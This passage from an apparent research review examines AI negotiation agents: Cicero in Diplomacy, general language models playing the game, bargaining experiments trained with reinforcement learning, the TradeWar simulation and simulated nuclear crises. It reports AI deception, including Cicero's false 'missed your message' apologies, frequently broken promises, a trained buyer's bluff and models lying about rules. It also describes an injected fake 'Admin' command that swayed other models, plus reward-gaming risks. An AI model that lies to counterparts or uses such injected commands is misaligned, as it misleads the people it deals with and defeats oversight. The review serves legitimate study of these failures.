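For each message, Cicero forms what its designers call an intent, which pairs its own planned orders with orders for the recipient. It chooses the recipient's orders that would help Cicero most from those the recipient is likely to give. The language model then writes candidate messages based on the conversation, the board and this intent. For example, if the intent includes Austrian support for a move into Bulgaria, the message may ask Austria for that support.

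To teach the model this connection, the researchers labelled each message in the old games with the orders most likely to follow it. They trained the labelling program on conversations in which the players had apparently told the truth. Expert players later judged messages in 126 situations. Before any filtering, 93 percent of the messages were consistent with Cicero's plan and 87 percent with the state of the board. The experts rated 37 percent as notably better than an average player's message.

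Filters then remove bad candidate messages. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense, and in a small test they caught 83 percent of it. Another filter removes messages that contradict the intent. A third estimates how each message would change the other players' moves and removes those that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as a message telling a player where Cicero is about to attack them. Cicero redoes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and the last plan becomes its orders.

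Zijlstra noticed a side effect of this combination. When Cicero was about to attack someone, the language model wrote honest messages about the attack, the filter rejected them all, and the victim heard nothing. On the next turn Cicero often apologised for not having seen a message in time, probably because people write this after a silence. Players often accepted the excuse as long as Cicero did not use it on them repeatedly, according to Zijlstra's account, which Dharna and colleagues collected.

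The apology was false, even though the designers had trained Cicero to be honest about its plans. Intents cover only orders, so they could not stop the model from inventing a reason for its silence. The excuse was plausible because players who have five minutes to answer six people do miss messages. An embassy that ignored a note for a week would have trouble using the same excuse.

### Forty games in 2022

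Cicero played 40 league games between 19 August and 13 October 2022 and placed in the top 10 percent. It sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents. It ranked second among the 19 participants who had played at least five games. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

These were fast games, with five minutes for each round of talks. Players could not see one another's usernames, and although the website mentioned that it took part in AI research, nobody told them that a machine was in their game. One player said in the chat after a game that they suspected this, but the others did not realize it. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero's mistakes were harder to notice because players had little time and because people sometimes make similar mistakes. They expected slower games, with longer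 and more detailed talks, to be harder for Cicero.

Cicero clearly coped with new opponents, but it is less clear how. Its score reflects both its tactics and its messages, so a strong tactician who wrote mediocre messages might have earned the same score.

Cicero's designers also named limits that would matter more outside the game. Cicero considered how a conversation would affect the current turn, but not how it would affect its relationship with the other player over the whole game. It also had little control over when to ask a question, reveal information or explain its actions. Diplomats do all three when they privately sound out another delegation, often with no immediate move in mind.

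### Games against people who knew

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined Cicero's communication separately from its tactics. The researchers recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each of the 24 games had two to four human players, with copies of Cicero in the other seats, and rounds of talks lasted up to ten minutes. Unlike Meta, the researchers told players beforehand that an AI would be present, and asked them to guess which opponents were human. Telling the players made the games closer to diplomacy between states, where a government would probably know, or soon find out, that it was bargaining with an AI system.

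Measuring persuasion requires knowing what a player would have done without the conversation, so the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks and read Cicero's plans from its logs. A program trained on 8,878 annotated passages translated the messages into statements about moves. The researchers counted persuasion as successful if, for example, Germany planned to enter the North Sea but went to Sweden after England suggested it. They counted a commitment as broken if Germany promised to go to Sweden but went elsewhere. People also marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as truthful or a lie.

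When experts checked a sample of about 4,800 messages, they confirmed 81 percent of the cases the program had automatically flagged as persuasion, but only 51 percent of those it had flagged as broken commitments. The program missed vague promises, such as an offer of a long alliance, because they named no move.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. Cicero won from about 20 percent of its seats, and people won from about 6 percent of theirs. The gap also varied by country. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and people with 1.0, whereas as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

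Cicero was much less impressive as a persuader. People and Cicero both tried to change a recipient's plan in about 8 percent of their messages. When the recipient was a person, people succeeded in 21.1 percent of their attempts and Cicero in only 10.9 percent. People changed Cicero's plan in only 8.6 percent of their attempts. Such resistance could protect an agent from manipulation, but could also make the agent ignore good proposals.

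To test whether Cicero needed its messages, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 more games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary messages, messages restricted to game moves, or random messages from old human games. Copies sending restricted messages did best, but they gained only 0.2 supply centres over those sending random ones, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

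This supports the view that Cicero won mainly by tactics, but it doesn't prove it, because copies of one program already predict each other well and messages give them less new information than they would give a stranger. A better test would have Cicero play against people without sending messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggested a similar experiment for future work, a small set of games in which Cicero could discuss only moves.

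Jonathan May, one of the researchers, was blunter about Cicero's messages in an interview with the University of Southern California: "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage" (quoted in Lee 2024, *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*). He added that the messages didn't reflect what Cicero was doing. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that Cicero broke a detected commitment in 0.76 percent of its messages to people, about half the rate at which people did so to each other. Perhaps he was thinking of longer conversations, where Cicero could agree enthusiastically to an alliance and then suggest no way to build it. In one exchange, a player complained about how hard it was to coordinate in silence, and France replied with several cheerful messages asking what the plan was.

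People lied to Cicero more often than to each other. Lee reports that they lied more to it once they recognised it as an AI. The underlying counts are 273 deliberate lies to Cicero and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both by the total number of messages people sent, which gives 3.7 and 0.6 percent, a sixfold difference. But people also sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other, because it held more seats. As a share of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, lies made up roughly 5 percent for Cicero and 2 percent for people.

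The difference is still large, but it is between recipients rather than between the same player's behaviour before and after recognising the machine, so the phrase "once they recognized it" goes slightly beyond the published figures. It is still plausible, because players could identify the machines fairly well by the end of the first turn and better by the end of the game. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero because they believed it held no grudges.

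People thought 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people, although Cicero was more reliable by the researchers' measure. They were also poor at spotting lies, and caught only five of the 45 that other people told them.

If officials reacted the same way, an AI negotiator would hear more lies than a human diplomat and get less credit for telling the truth. A better language model wouldn't necessarily fix this. Giving the agent a memory of past dealings, and telling the other side about it, might help, because they would then have a reason to care about the agent's opinion of them.

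Part of Cicero's weakness at persuasion could have the same cause. Every player knew that machines were present, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from poor messages and how much from suspicion. The language model also dates from 2022, and current models write far better, so the 10.9 percent shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current agents. Wongkamjan and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which concluded that AI can match people at persuasion.

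### General language models take over the board

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets off-the-shelf language models play the full game. The software describes the board in words, lists the legal moves, and passes messages between players. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The score added the years a model survived, its supply centres and a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, just ahead of Kimi-K2 with 40.6, while the smallest model scored 29.4. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

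The more lasting result is that the models' play depended heavily on their instructions. Models wasted many turns by ordering their units to stay put. When the researchers told Devstral-Small in strong terms to attack, its victories as France rose from 3 in 10 games to 9 in 10. An official who wrote the instructions for a negotiating model could change its behaviour as much, perhaps without meaning to.

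Talking did not always help the stronger player. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on this score without messages, but by only 0.65 with them, a lead that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from players with whom it had built good relationships. That reluctance is a handicap in the game, but it might be a virtue between states that will still be neighbours after the talks.

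The models' promises were unreliable. Another language model compared what each of four models promised while playing France with what it then ordered, over eight games per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 percent. These rates aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76 percent, which counts broken commitments as a share of all messages, not of promises. Some promises may have been broken through incompetence, since the game engine rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders, though the reason matters little to the other side in a negotiation.

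Duffy and colleagues also found that language models can be swayed by a trick that would not work on a human ambassador. They set up a game in which all six other powers considered Turkey an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a given method. Apologies and lies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command hidden in an ordinary message ("Admin: This is a non-optional command") shifted the recipients' attitudes more than twice as far as the most effective honest or dishonest argument. All the recipients were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, so stronger models may resist such commands.

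General models were weaker at tactics until researchers trained them for the game. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plays Diplomacy without messages and chooses orders for one unit at a time. The researchers trained its language model towards the same balance of human habit and expected value that Cicero uses. Against six copies of DipNet, the agent scored 9.9 percent before this training, which is below par, and 29.4 percent once trained. In a mixed pool of agents, it averaged 23.0 percent to Cicero's 20.8, using 1.5 percent as much training data as Cicero.

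The comparison covered only moves, since Cicero could not send messages. In the main test, Cicero also played without its usual search, but when the researchers switched the search back on, DipLLM still scored higher than would be expected of an equally strong player. DipLLM shows that a general model can learn the tactics with few resources. It doesn't show whether people would believe the model, because DipLLM doesn't send messages and didn't play against people.

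In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in human games from webDiplomacy, including discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising, and reassuring a partner. Players who used more of each tactic tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20).

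These correlations are modest, and the strongest accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in gains. They also don't show that the tactics caused the gains, because a player who is doing well has more to offer and more people to talk to. Winners used the tactics more often than losers with the same number of centres, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

Li and colleagues then gave three language models 1,000 situations from the human games and had each reply to a partner's last message. All three differed from people, especially in how rarely they shared personal thoughts or reassured the partner. The largest model, with 24 billion parameters, was the most human-like, and a small model trained mainly to reason about mathematics and code was the least. Further training on 18,420 messages from successful human players brought all three closer to the human pattern, though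 the shortage of reassurance largely remained. The researchers did not test whether the new style helped the models win more games, and a model could well imitate a good negotiator's manner while proposing bad moves.

By 2026 researchers were training much larger models on the full game. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two training runs of Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters. The reward gave one point for each supply centre gained and 0.02 for each message sent while players were planning moves, so fifty messages were worth as much as a centre. Only one run improved the model's play.

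Yan and colleagues also found that rewarded behaviour spread to similar actions that were not rewarded. Two of the clearest differences between early and late training were how often the model asked questions to gather intelligence and how often it posed as Napoleon or another emperor with royal titles. Asking questions is a useful habit for a diplomat, but a ministry would want to find out about the impersonation before the model's first meeting.

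Other work from 2026 addresses Cicero's neglect of relationships or uses new games or maps. Lapso, Peterson and Miller (2026), in *Cognitive team models in press Diplomacy*, built agents that model the other players and predict when they will join or desert a coalition. O'Neill (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, introduced a new conquest game for language models and ran over 1,100 games with more than 16,000 private conversations. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a version of Diplomacy set among the Chinese Warring States, in which copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play all seven seats.

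Having models play each other can produce far more games than people would play, but it brings back the problem DORA had, since an agent that does well against programs may have adapted to how programs play. The games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran still appear to be the most detailed record of people knowingly bargaining with a Diplomacy agent, and nobody seems to have repeated them with a current model. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, because at $70 a seat, the human players in all 24 games would have cost about $4,800, roughly a sixth of the $30,000 that Yan and colleagues gave as the cost of their training.

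## Experiments that train in one bargaining task and test in another

Several research groups have trained an agent on one bargaining task and then changed something before testing it. Most changed the opponent, a few changed the payoffs, and the only change of domain was from one kind of commercial contract to another. These experiments still come closer to a direct test of transfer than games of Diplomacy do, because the researchers knew what the agent had practised and what was new to it.

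### Books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), an early example from Facebook, pairs of online workers chatted to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points for the whole pool. If they failed to agree, both scored nothing. In an invented case with one book, two hats and three balls, the first player values the book at 4 and each hat at 3, and the second values the book at 4 and each ball at 2. The first should take the hats, the second should take the balls, and they should haggle only over the book. Whoever gets the book scores 10 points, and the other scores 6.

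The researchers collected 5,808 conversations and trained a small language model to imitate them. The imitator was fluent but conceded too easily, so they trained a copy of it by reinforcement learning, with the original imitator as its partner and the points it scored as the reward. They kept the partner fixed because when both models were learning, their language drifted away from human language. Even with a fixed partner, they had to add more imitation training after every four steps of reinforcement learning, and the copy's language was still a little less human than the imitator's.

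On divisions it had not seen in training, the trained agent beat its practice partner 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people, who thought they were talking to other people, it lost 4.3 to 5.0. The plain imitator scored 4.7 against people, so the extra training had made the agent worse at bargaining with them. The trained agent got slightly more out of each deal than the imitator (6.4 points instead of 6.2) but reached a deal in only 67 percent of conversations, compared with 77 percent. It had practised on a partner that conceded more than people did.

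Another version also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue. It outscored people 4.6 to 4.2, but 43 percent of its conversations ended without a deal. Both sides scored less than the 6.0 points each that people averaged when bargaining with each other, which is a poor result for anyone who cares about more than beating the other side.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to this game with GPT-3.5, a much more capable language model. They made each player's reward

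*R* = *X* + *λY*

where *X* is the player's own points and *Y* is the other player's. With *λ* at 0 the players care only about themselves, as in the original game. With *λ* at 1 they want the largest total, and with *λ* at −1 each wants to beat the other. In each round of training the model played 500 games against a copy of itself, and the researchers then trained it to imitate its own above-average conversations.

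After up to ten rounds, the self-interested model's score had risen from 0.4 to 5.8 against its copy and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. The cooperative model's score had risen from 0.7 to 12.1 with its copy and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people. The theory of self-play gives no reason to expect such good transfer to people. GPT-3.5 probably had an advantage over agents trained from scratch, because it had already learned English and a good deal about how people bargain.

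Most of what carried over, though, was basic competence. Before training, the self-interested model often invented items that weren't in the pool, and it reached agreement with people in only 13 percent of games, compared with 77 percent afterwards. Dividing the scores by these rates gives roughly six points per completed deal both before and after, so training helped the model reach agreement but hardly improved the deals it got. Liao and colleagues also found no sign that self-play had taught it negotiating tactics. Training on 300 human conversations, without any self-play, brought the score against people to 4.8, about the same as after self-play.

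The version with *λ* at −1 failed, although a two-player constant-sum game is the one case in which self-play is safe in theory. The model got better at reaching agreement with its copies but did not improve against GPT-4, and in early trials it routinely failed to agree with people. This is consistent with the theory, because a player who refuses every deal can never lose: any deal that gives one player a positive reward gives the other a negative one, and failing to agree gives both zero. Training therefore gives the model very little incentive to learn how to make a deal.

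### Greed, and a way of training against it

Reinforcement learning can also remove a language model's existing cooperative habits. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) built a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins in each of several rounds. Hidden hands of rock, paper, scissors determine which player gets 10 points per coin and which gets 1. The players send each other one message and then say how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, they get coins in proportion to their requests.

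If both players ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5 per player. If they let whoever values the coins more take all ten, the average is 50. Luck evens out over the rounds, so both players do better this way as long as they trust each other.

Models from several developers all became greedier when the researchers trained them against copies of themselves. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins. Models rewarded for the two players' combined total averaged 49.9 with each other, but against greedy models they got 17.5 and the greedy models got 50.6. A government would want neither agent, since the greedy one wastes almost half of what is available and greedy opponents can exploit the generous one.

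Piche and colleagues then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how strongly training reinforces each action. In simplified form, the weight on an action is

*A*₁ + *βHA*₂

Here *A*₁ is how much better the action turned out for the agent than expected, *A*₂ is the same quantity for the other player, *H* adds up how well the agent has done recently, and *β* sets the strength of the correction. Training favours actions that also help the other player when the agent has been doing well (*H* is positive) and actions that hurt the other player when it has been doing badly (*H* is negative), so the agent learns to return good treatment and punish greed.

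This agent averaged 41.6 when playing with copies of itself. Against greedy models it got 26.2 to their 30.0, so it lost a little but was hard to exploit. A new model trained to earn as much as it could from this agent learned to cooperate, whereas one trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, learned to cheat, sometimes by lying about which hand beats which.

Reciprocity of this sort would be useful between states. But two of the eight main training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three runs with another developer's model broke down into malformed text. Training also requires the other player's payoffs, which a simulator can supply but a foreign government won't disclose.

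### Haggling over a price

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters to buy consumer goods. The buyer knows its budget *B*, and the seller, an untrained copy of the same model, knows its cost *C*. If they agree on a price *P*, the buyer's reward is

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

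If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, a price of $35 earns the buyer a reward of 0.75, because the buyer gets three quarters of the bargaining range. No deal earns 0, and an offer above the budget ends the talks with a reward of −1. In some cases the cost is higher than the budget, so there is no bargaining range and the buyer should walk away. The researchers' software stopped the seller from going below its cost, which kept the buyer from profiting from the seller's mistakes.

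The buyer went through four phases in 60 rounds of training. At first it usually opened close to its budget, but by round 12 it had learned to open very low. Between rounds 12 and 20, the talks were long and often failed because sellers wouldn't accept such low offers. From round 20 to 30, it opened a little higher, conceded more, and reached deals more often again. After that, its opening offers fell again and the conversations grew longer, but about 90 percent still ended in a deal.

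Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion. But the buyer may just have learned how long this particular seller would hold out, so the tests against other sellers matter. The researchers tested the trained buyer on 128 products kept out of training and compared it with GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task.

| Seller | Reward of the trained buyer | Reward of GPT-5.4 as buyer |
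|---|---|---|
| The kind used in training | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| A seller told to beg | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| A seller told to insult and threaten | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| A seller told to refuse nearly every offer | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Before training, the buyer earned 0.01 from the usual seller. Kimi-K2, with about a trillion parameters, earned 0.34. When the seller was GPT-5.4, the trained buyer's reward fell by almost half, and the untrained GPT-5.4 buyer's reward fell by slightly more. The trained buyer's drop is therefore probably due more to a tougher seller than to a loss of skill, which is good evidence that its skill transfers to new opponents.

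The figures for the trained buyer against the GPT-5.4 seller are not quite consistent. The published values for the buyer's average reward and its share of the range in completed deals are both 0.41, but it closed only 75 percent of the possible deals, so its average reward should be well below its share. If 0.41 is the share per completed deal, the average reward would be nearer 0.3, still ahead of the other buyers.

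The buyer's offers for one of the new products show what it had learned. Its budget was $56. Before training, it opened at $50 and went straight to $56 when the seller asked for $60. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, told the seller "I can go no higher" when it had $26 left, and bought at $30. The reward includes no penalty for this bluff because the buyer never meets the seller again, whereas a diplomat whose final offer turns out not to be final will be believed less next time.

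Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result from reinforcement learning in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. They first trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate negotiations between two copies of a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 as the opponent. They tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, an opponent not used in training.

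Imitation made the models much tougher, and this carried over to the new opponent. When the smaller model bought from o3-mini, its share of the bargaining range in completed deals rose from 11 to 36 percent. On the cheapest fifth of goods, its share rose from 2 to 32 percent, so the model had learned to bargain in proportion to the price rather than just memorising good prices for expensive goods. But some models became too stubborn. When the larger model sold to o3-mini, it closed 41 percent of possible deals, down from 95 percent before training.

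Reinforcement learning then undid both changes. The larger seller went back to closing 96 percent of possible deals, and the smaller buyer's share dropped to 12 percent. The smaller model also sold at a loss more often. In cases with no bargaining range, it made a losing deal with o3-mini 4 percent of the time before any training, 0.25 percent after imitation, and 6.5 percent after reinforcement learning.

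Bergemann and colleagues blame their reward. A seller with a cost of $50 that accepts $40 has lost $10, but the bargaining part of the reward gave it zero, the same as for walking away, so a deal could never score worse than no deal. This explains the losing deals well, but it can't fully explain the lost toughness, because Liu and colleagues also gave zero for walking away and their buyer learned to hold out. Bergemann and colleagues' reward also offered up to 1.5 points for well-formed messages and consistent offers, but at most 1 for the share of the range, which may have weakened the incentive to bargain. The two teams also used different models and opponents, and neither tested its agents on people.

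### Contracts with several terms

Treaties usually have many terms, and so do the contracts in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026), where sellers negotiated seven to ten terms at once. On some terms, such as price, one side's gain is the other's loss. On others, the two sides may care to different degrees, so a seller can give up a term it cares little about in exchange for one it values more. A seller scores from 0 for its worst contract to 1 for its best, and −0.3 if there is no deal.

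Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers against two GPT models as buyers in eight commercial domains. They then tested the sellers against two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, and added a ninth domain, the sale of a used car. They also tripled the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model.

| Size of seller (billions of parameters) | Gain from training | Gain with the learning rate tripled |
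|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| 4.5 | 0.023 | 0.089 |
| 12 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| 31 | 0.078 | 0.080 |

Larger models seemed to learn more at the original learning rate, but tripling the rate removed most of this pattern, so a small model that fails to learn may just need different settings. The gains were also modest. The 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.53 before training and 0.60 after training at the tripled rate, so most of its skill came from its general ability. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.52 in the same role.

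The used-car sale is the only change of domain in these experiments, and the evidence from it is weak. Only two of the eight trained sellers had gains that the researchers could distinguish from zero, 0.032 and 0.059. Each seller had only 128 car negotiations. The researchers planned to double that number if the results were unclear, but didn't because of the cost. The used-car contract also has the same structure as the contracts in training, so this was a much smaller change than going from a car sale to a ceasefire would be.

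An agent can look better than it is when it is tested against the kind of opponent it trained with. The smallest model, trained only against GPT models, had an average gain of 0.050 at ten times the original learning rate. But it scored 0.175 more against the GPT buyer than against Claude, a much larger gap than for the other sellers of that size. Its messages had also deteriorated, and 92 percent of them contained stray fragments of code. If a ministry trained its agent on simulations built from one country's diplomats, good results in those simulations could be just as misleading about how the agent would perform against other countries' diplomats.

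Tabacof and Joglekar also measured where the sellers' gains came from. At the original learning rate, the two largest sellers mostly took value from the buyer, who lost about 90 percent as much as the seller gained. At the tripled rate, the buyer lost only about half as much as the seller gained, and the two sides' combined score rose slightly. So an agent can learn to find joint gains even when it is rewarded only for its own side's result, though it won't do so reliably.

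These sellers always scored less for no deal than for the worst possible contract, so they never had a good reason to walk away. States often do, because they would be better off keeping things as they are than accepting the proposed treaty.

### From simple games to other tasks

SPIRAL and MARS, two methods from 2025 for training language models by self-play, worked well on games with few possible moves, such as tic-tac-toe and a tiny version of poker. SPIRAL's games also included a simplified negotiation over two commodities. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied both methods and a new one of their own to three conversational games, including a fuller version of the negotiation with five commodities.

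Some skill carried over from the games to other tasks. On eight tests of mathematics and general knowledge, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 34.4 percent before training on games, 39.3 percent after SPIRAL and 40.4 percent after MARS. But the model had previously learned only to predict text, and almost any training that gets such a model to reason before it answers may improve its scores on such tests.

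Negotiation transferred less well. In the standard game, some commodities are always worth more than others, so an agent can learn which ones to prefer. Wang and colleagues tested the models on a variant that changes the values in every game and allows six turns instead of ten. None of the other experiments changes the payoffs as clearly.

| Training of the 8-billion model | Games won, standard values | Games won, new values and less time |
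|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| SPIRAL | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| MARS | 16.1% | 7.6% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 31.9% | 17.1% |

SPIRAL's lead over the untrained model shrank from 11.6 points to 2.7. The time limit may explain part of this, because running out of turns counts as a draw. Since the researchers changed the values and the time limit together, we can't tell how much each mattered. They also didn't test whether a model trained on one of the three games could negotiate in another.

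The new method reduces the damage by addressing a problem in self-play. When copies of a model fall into a fixed pattern of play, every match ends the same way, and training stops improving the model because no choice leads to a better result than any other. The method detects this and gives extra weight to matches that end differently. The resulting model kept a much larger lead under the new values, although it still won only about half as often as before.

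All three methods train agents to pursue relative gains even though trade can benefit both players, a flaw that would matter more in diplomacy. The player who ends the trading game with the more valuable collection wins, and the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A swap that makes both players equally richer therefore brings neither closer to winning.

### TradeWar

In most of these experiments, the negotiation ends when the two sides agree. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) also simulates what happens after an agreement. Six invented countries trade with each other over five years and negotiate once a year. An agreement takes effect only if it specifies a tariff or a share of a country's imports. The software then applies the terms, calculates how many goods actually arrive, and updates each country's economy.

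A deal between two countries also affects the others. If a country buys 50 percent of its machinery from country A, 30 percent from B and 20 percent from C, and then promises C 40 percent, the shares of A and B shrink proportionally, to 37.5 and 22.5 percent. If C can't produce that much, the buyer receives less than it agreed to buy, even though everyone kept their promises.

The score is an index of economic health that combines growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and how far the country met its supply targets. In each game one type of agent ran three of the countries and a rival type ran the other three.

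| Agent | Agreement rate | Economic health |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Prompted language model | 75% | 57.1 |
| The same, with a memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC, which learns from outcomes | 85% | 68.8 |

The three language-model agents all used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. Unlike the others, TACTIC records what each past deal delivered, keeps a profile of each country's reliability, and writes itself advice for later talks. The underlying model doesn't change, so TACTIC learns from its notes rather than through reinforcement learning.

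Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of the agreements. Two countries can agree on "market access" without naming a tariff, or sign valid terms that deliver almost nothing. The warning is sensible, but their results support it only in part, because the five agents rank in the same order by agreement rate and by score. The agreement rate mainly misrepresents how much the agents differ. The prompted model agreed more than twice as often as the agent with fixed rules but scored only 10 points higher.

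TACTIC's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 games in a row against the same opponent. This doesn't test transfer, because the game and the opponent stayed the same. The score of a version that kept nothing between games also rose, from 58.4 to 65.2, perhaps because the later games happened to be easier. The stored lessons seem to account for only about half of TACTIC's improvement.

Two sudden shocks come closer to testing transfer. When the researchers cut off a high-technology export route, TACTIC's score fell by 17 percent and the prompted model's fell by 32 percent. When they halved the output of the main energy exporter, the scores fell by 25 and 42 percent, respectively. An agent that learns from the results of its deals may cope better when conditions change, at least inside this simulation.

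Kong and colleagues describe TradeWar as a stylised testbed that neither models real diplomacy nor forecasts what a policy would do, and they warn that different weights in the index could change the ranking of the agents. They also built TACTIC and the simulation together, so TACTIC may suit the simulation unusually well. TACTIC needed many simulated years of results to improve, which would be a problem for a ministry because governments rarely negotiate the same treaty repeatedly.

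### Who would score a treaty?

Each of these agents learned from a score that a computer could calculate within moments of the deal or, in TradeWar, after a few simulated months. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Haggling over a price has a checkable result, unlike negotiating most of a treaty.

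Parts of a real negotiation might be scored this way. In the invented fishing dispute, the first state needs at least 30,000 tonnes and the second will concede at most 55,000. Liu and colleagues' reward would be (*x* − 30)/25, where *x* is the first state's share in thousands of tonnes, so an agent that secured 45,000 tonnes would earn 0.6. The designers of a simulation choose both limits, while a ministry knows at best its own, though it could still reward the agent for each tonne above 30,000. Training of this kind would probably help first with tariff schedules, catch quotas and debt repayments.

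A judge has to grade the rest of the treaty. A panel of retired ambassadors could do it, but reinforcement learning takes thousands of examples, so a language model would have to do most of the grading. The agent would then learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. That might include clauses that sound balanced but settle nothing, much as the countries in TradeWar could agree on market access without changing any tariffs. Nobody would find out until the two governments tried to apply the text, possibly years later.

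A designer could instead combine everything into a fixed index, as Kong and colleagues did, but someone would have to choose the weights, and a state's ministries and parties disagree about them. The price experiments show that even a small gap in the reward can affect how an agent bargains. Bergemann and colleagues' reward didn't distinguish a losing deal from no deal, and one of their models sold at a loss more often. Liu and colleagues' reward didn't penalise bluffing, and their buyer bluffed. A ministry would have to decide how many tonnes its reputation for honesty is worth before it trained an agent even to bargain over fish.

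## Language models in simulated international crises

Researchers train agents on bargaining tasks that have little to do with war and peace. Simulated crises are closer to that subject, with language models playing the leaders of rival states while researchers record whether they threaten, fight or back down. Nobody trained the models for these games, so the experiments can't show whether practice in a game improves bargaining elsewhere, but they can test whether a model's behaviour in one crisis predicts its behaviour in another. If it doesn't, behaviour in simulations is unlikely to predict much about behaviour in a real crisis, which differs from all the simulated ones.

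In an early experiment of this kind, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of invented nations, and the models tended to escalate and build up arms. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, add that the arms races rarely ended in nuclear use, and that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the experiment, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), explains that the researchers ran it because many nations were considering autonomous AI agents for high-stakes decisions.

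In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 107 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams of players in the same crisis. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed when the researchers altered the scenario. The models are now several generations old, but the comparison with experts is still valuable because in later experiments models have often played only each other.

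### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented superpowers through a nuclear crisis. One state had more than five times as many nuclear warheads as the other, which had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

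On each turn, a model assesses the situation and how far it can trust its opponent, then predicts the opponent's next move. It then chooses a public signal of what it will do and a private action, which may differ from the signal. Both sides choose at the same time, as players of Diplomacy do when they write their orders. The models choose from a list of 30 actions described in words. Payne gives each action a number, which the models don't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. At 0, all forces return to their positions before the crisis.

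The side that takes the more escalatory action generally gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins the game. An action at the nuclear levels has a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving one to three steps up the list by accident, and only the side that took the action knows it was an accident.

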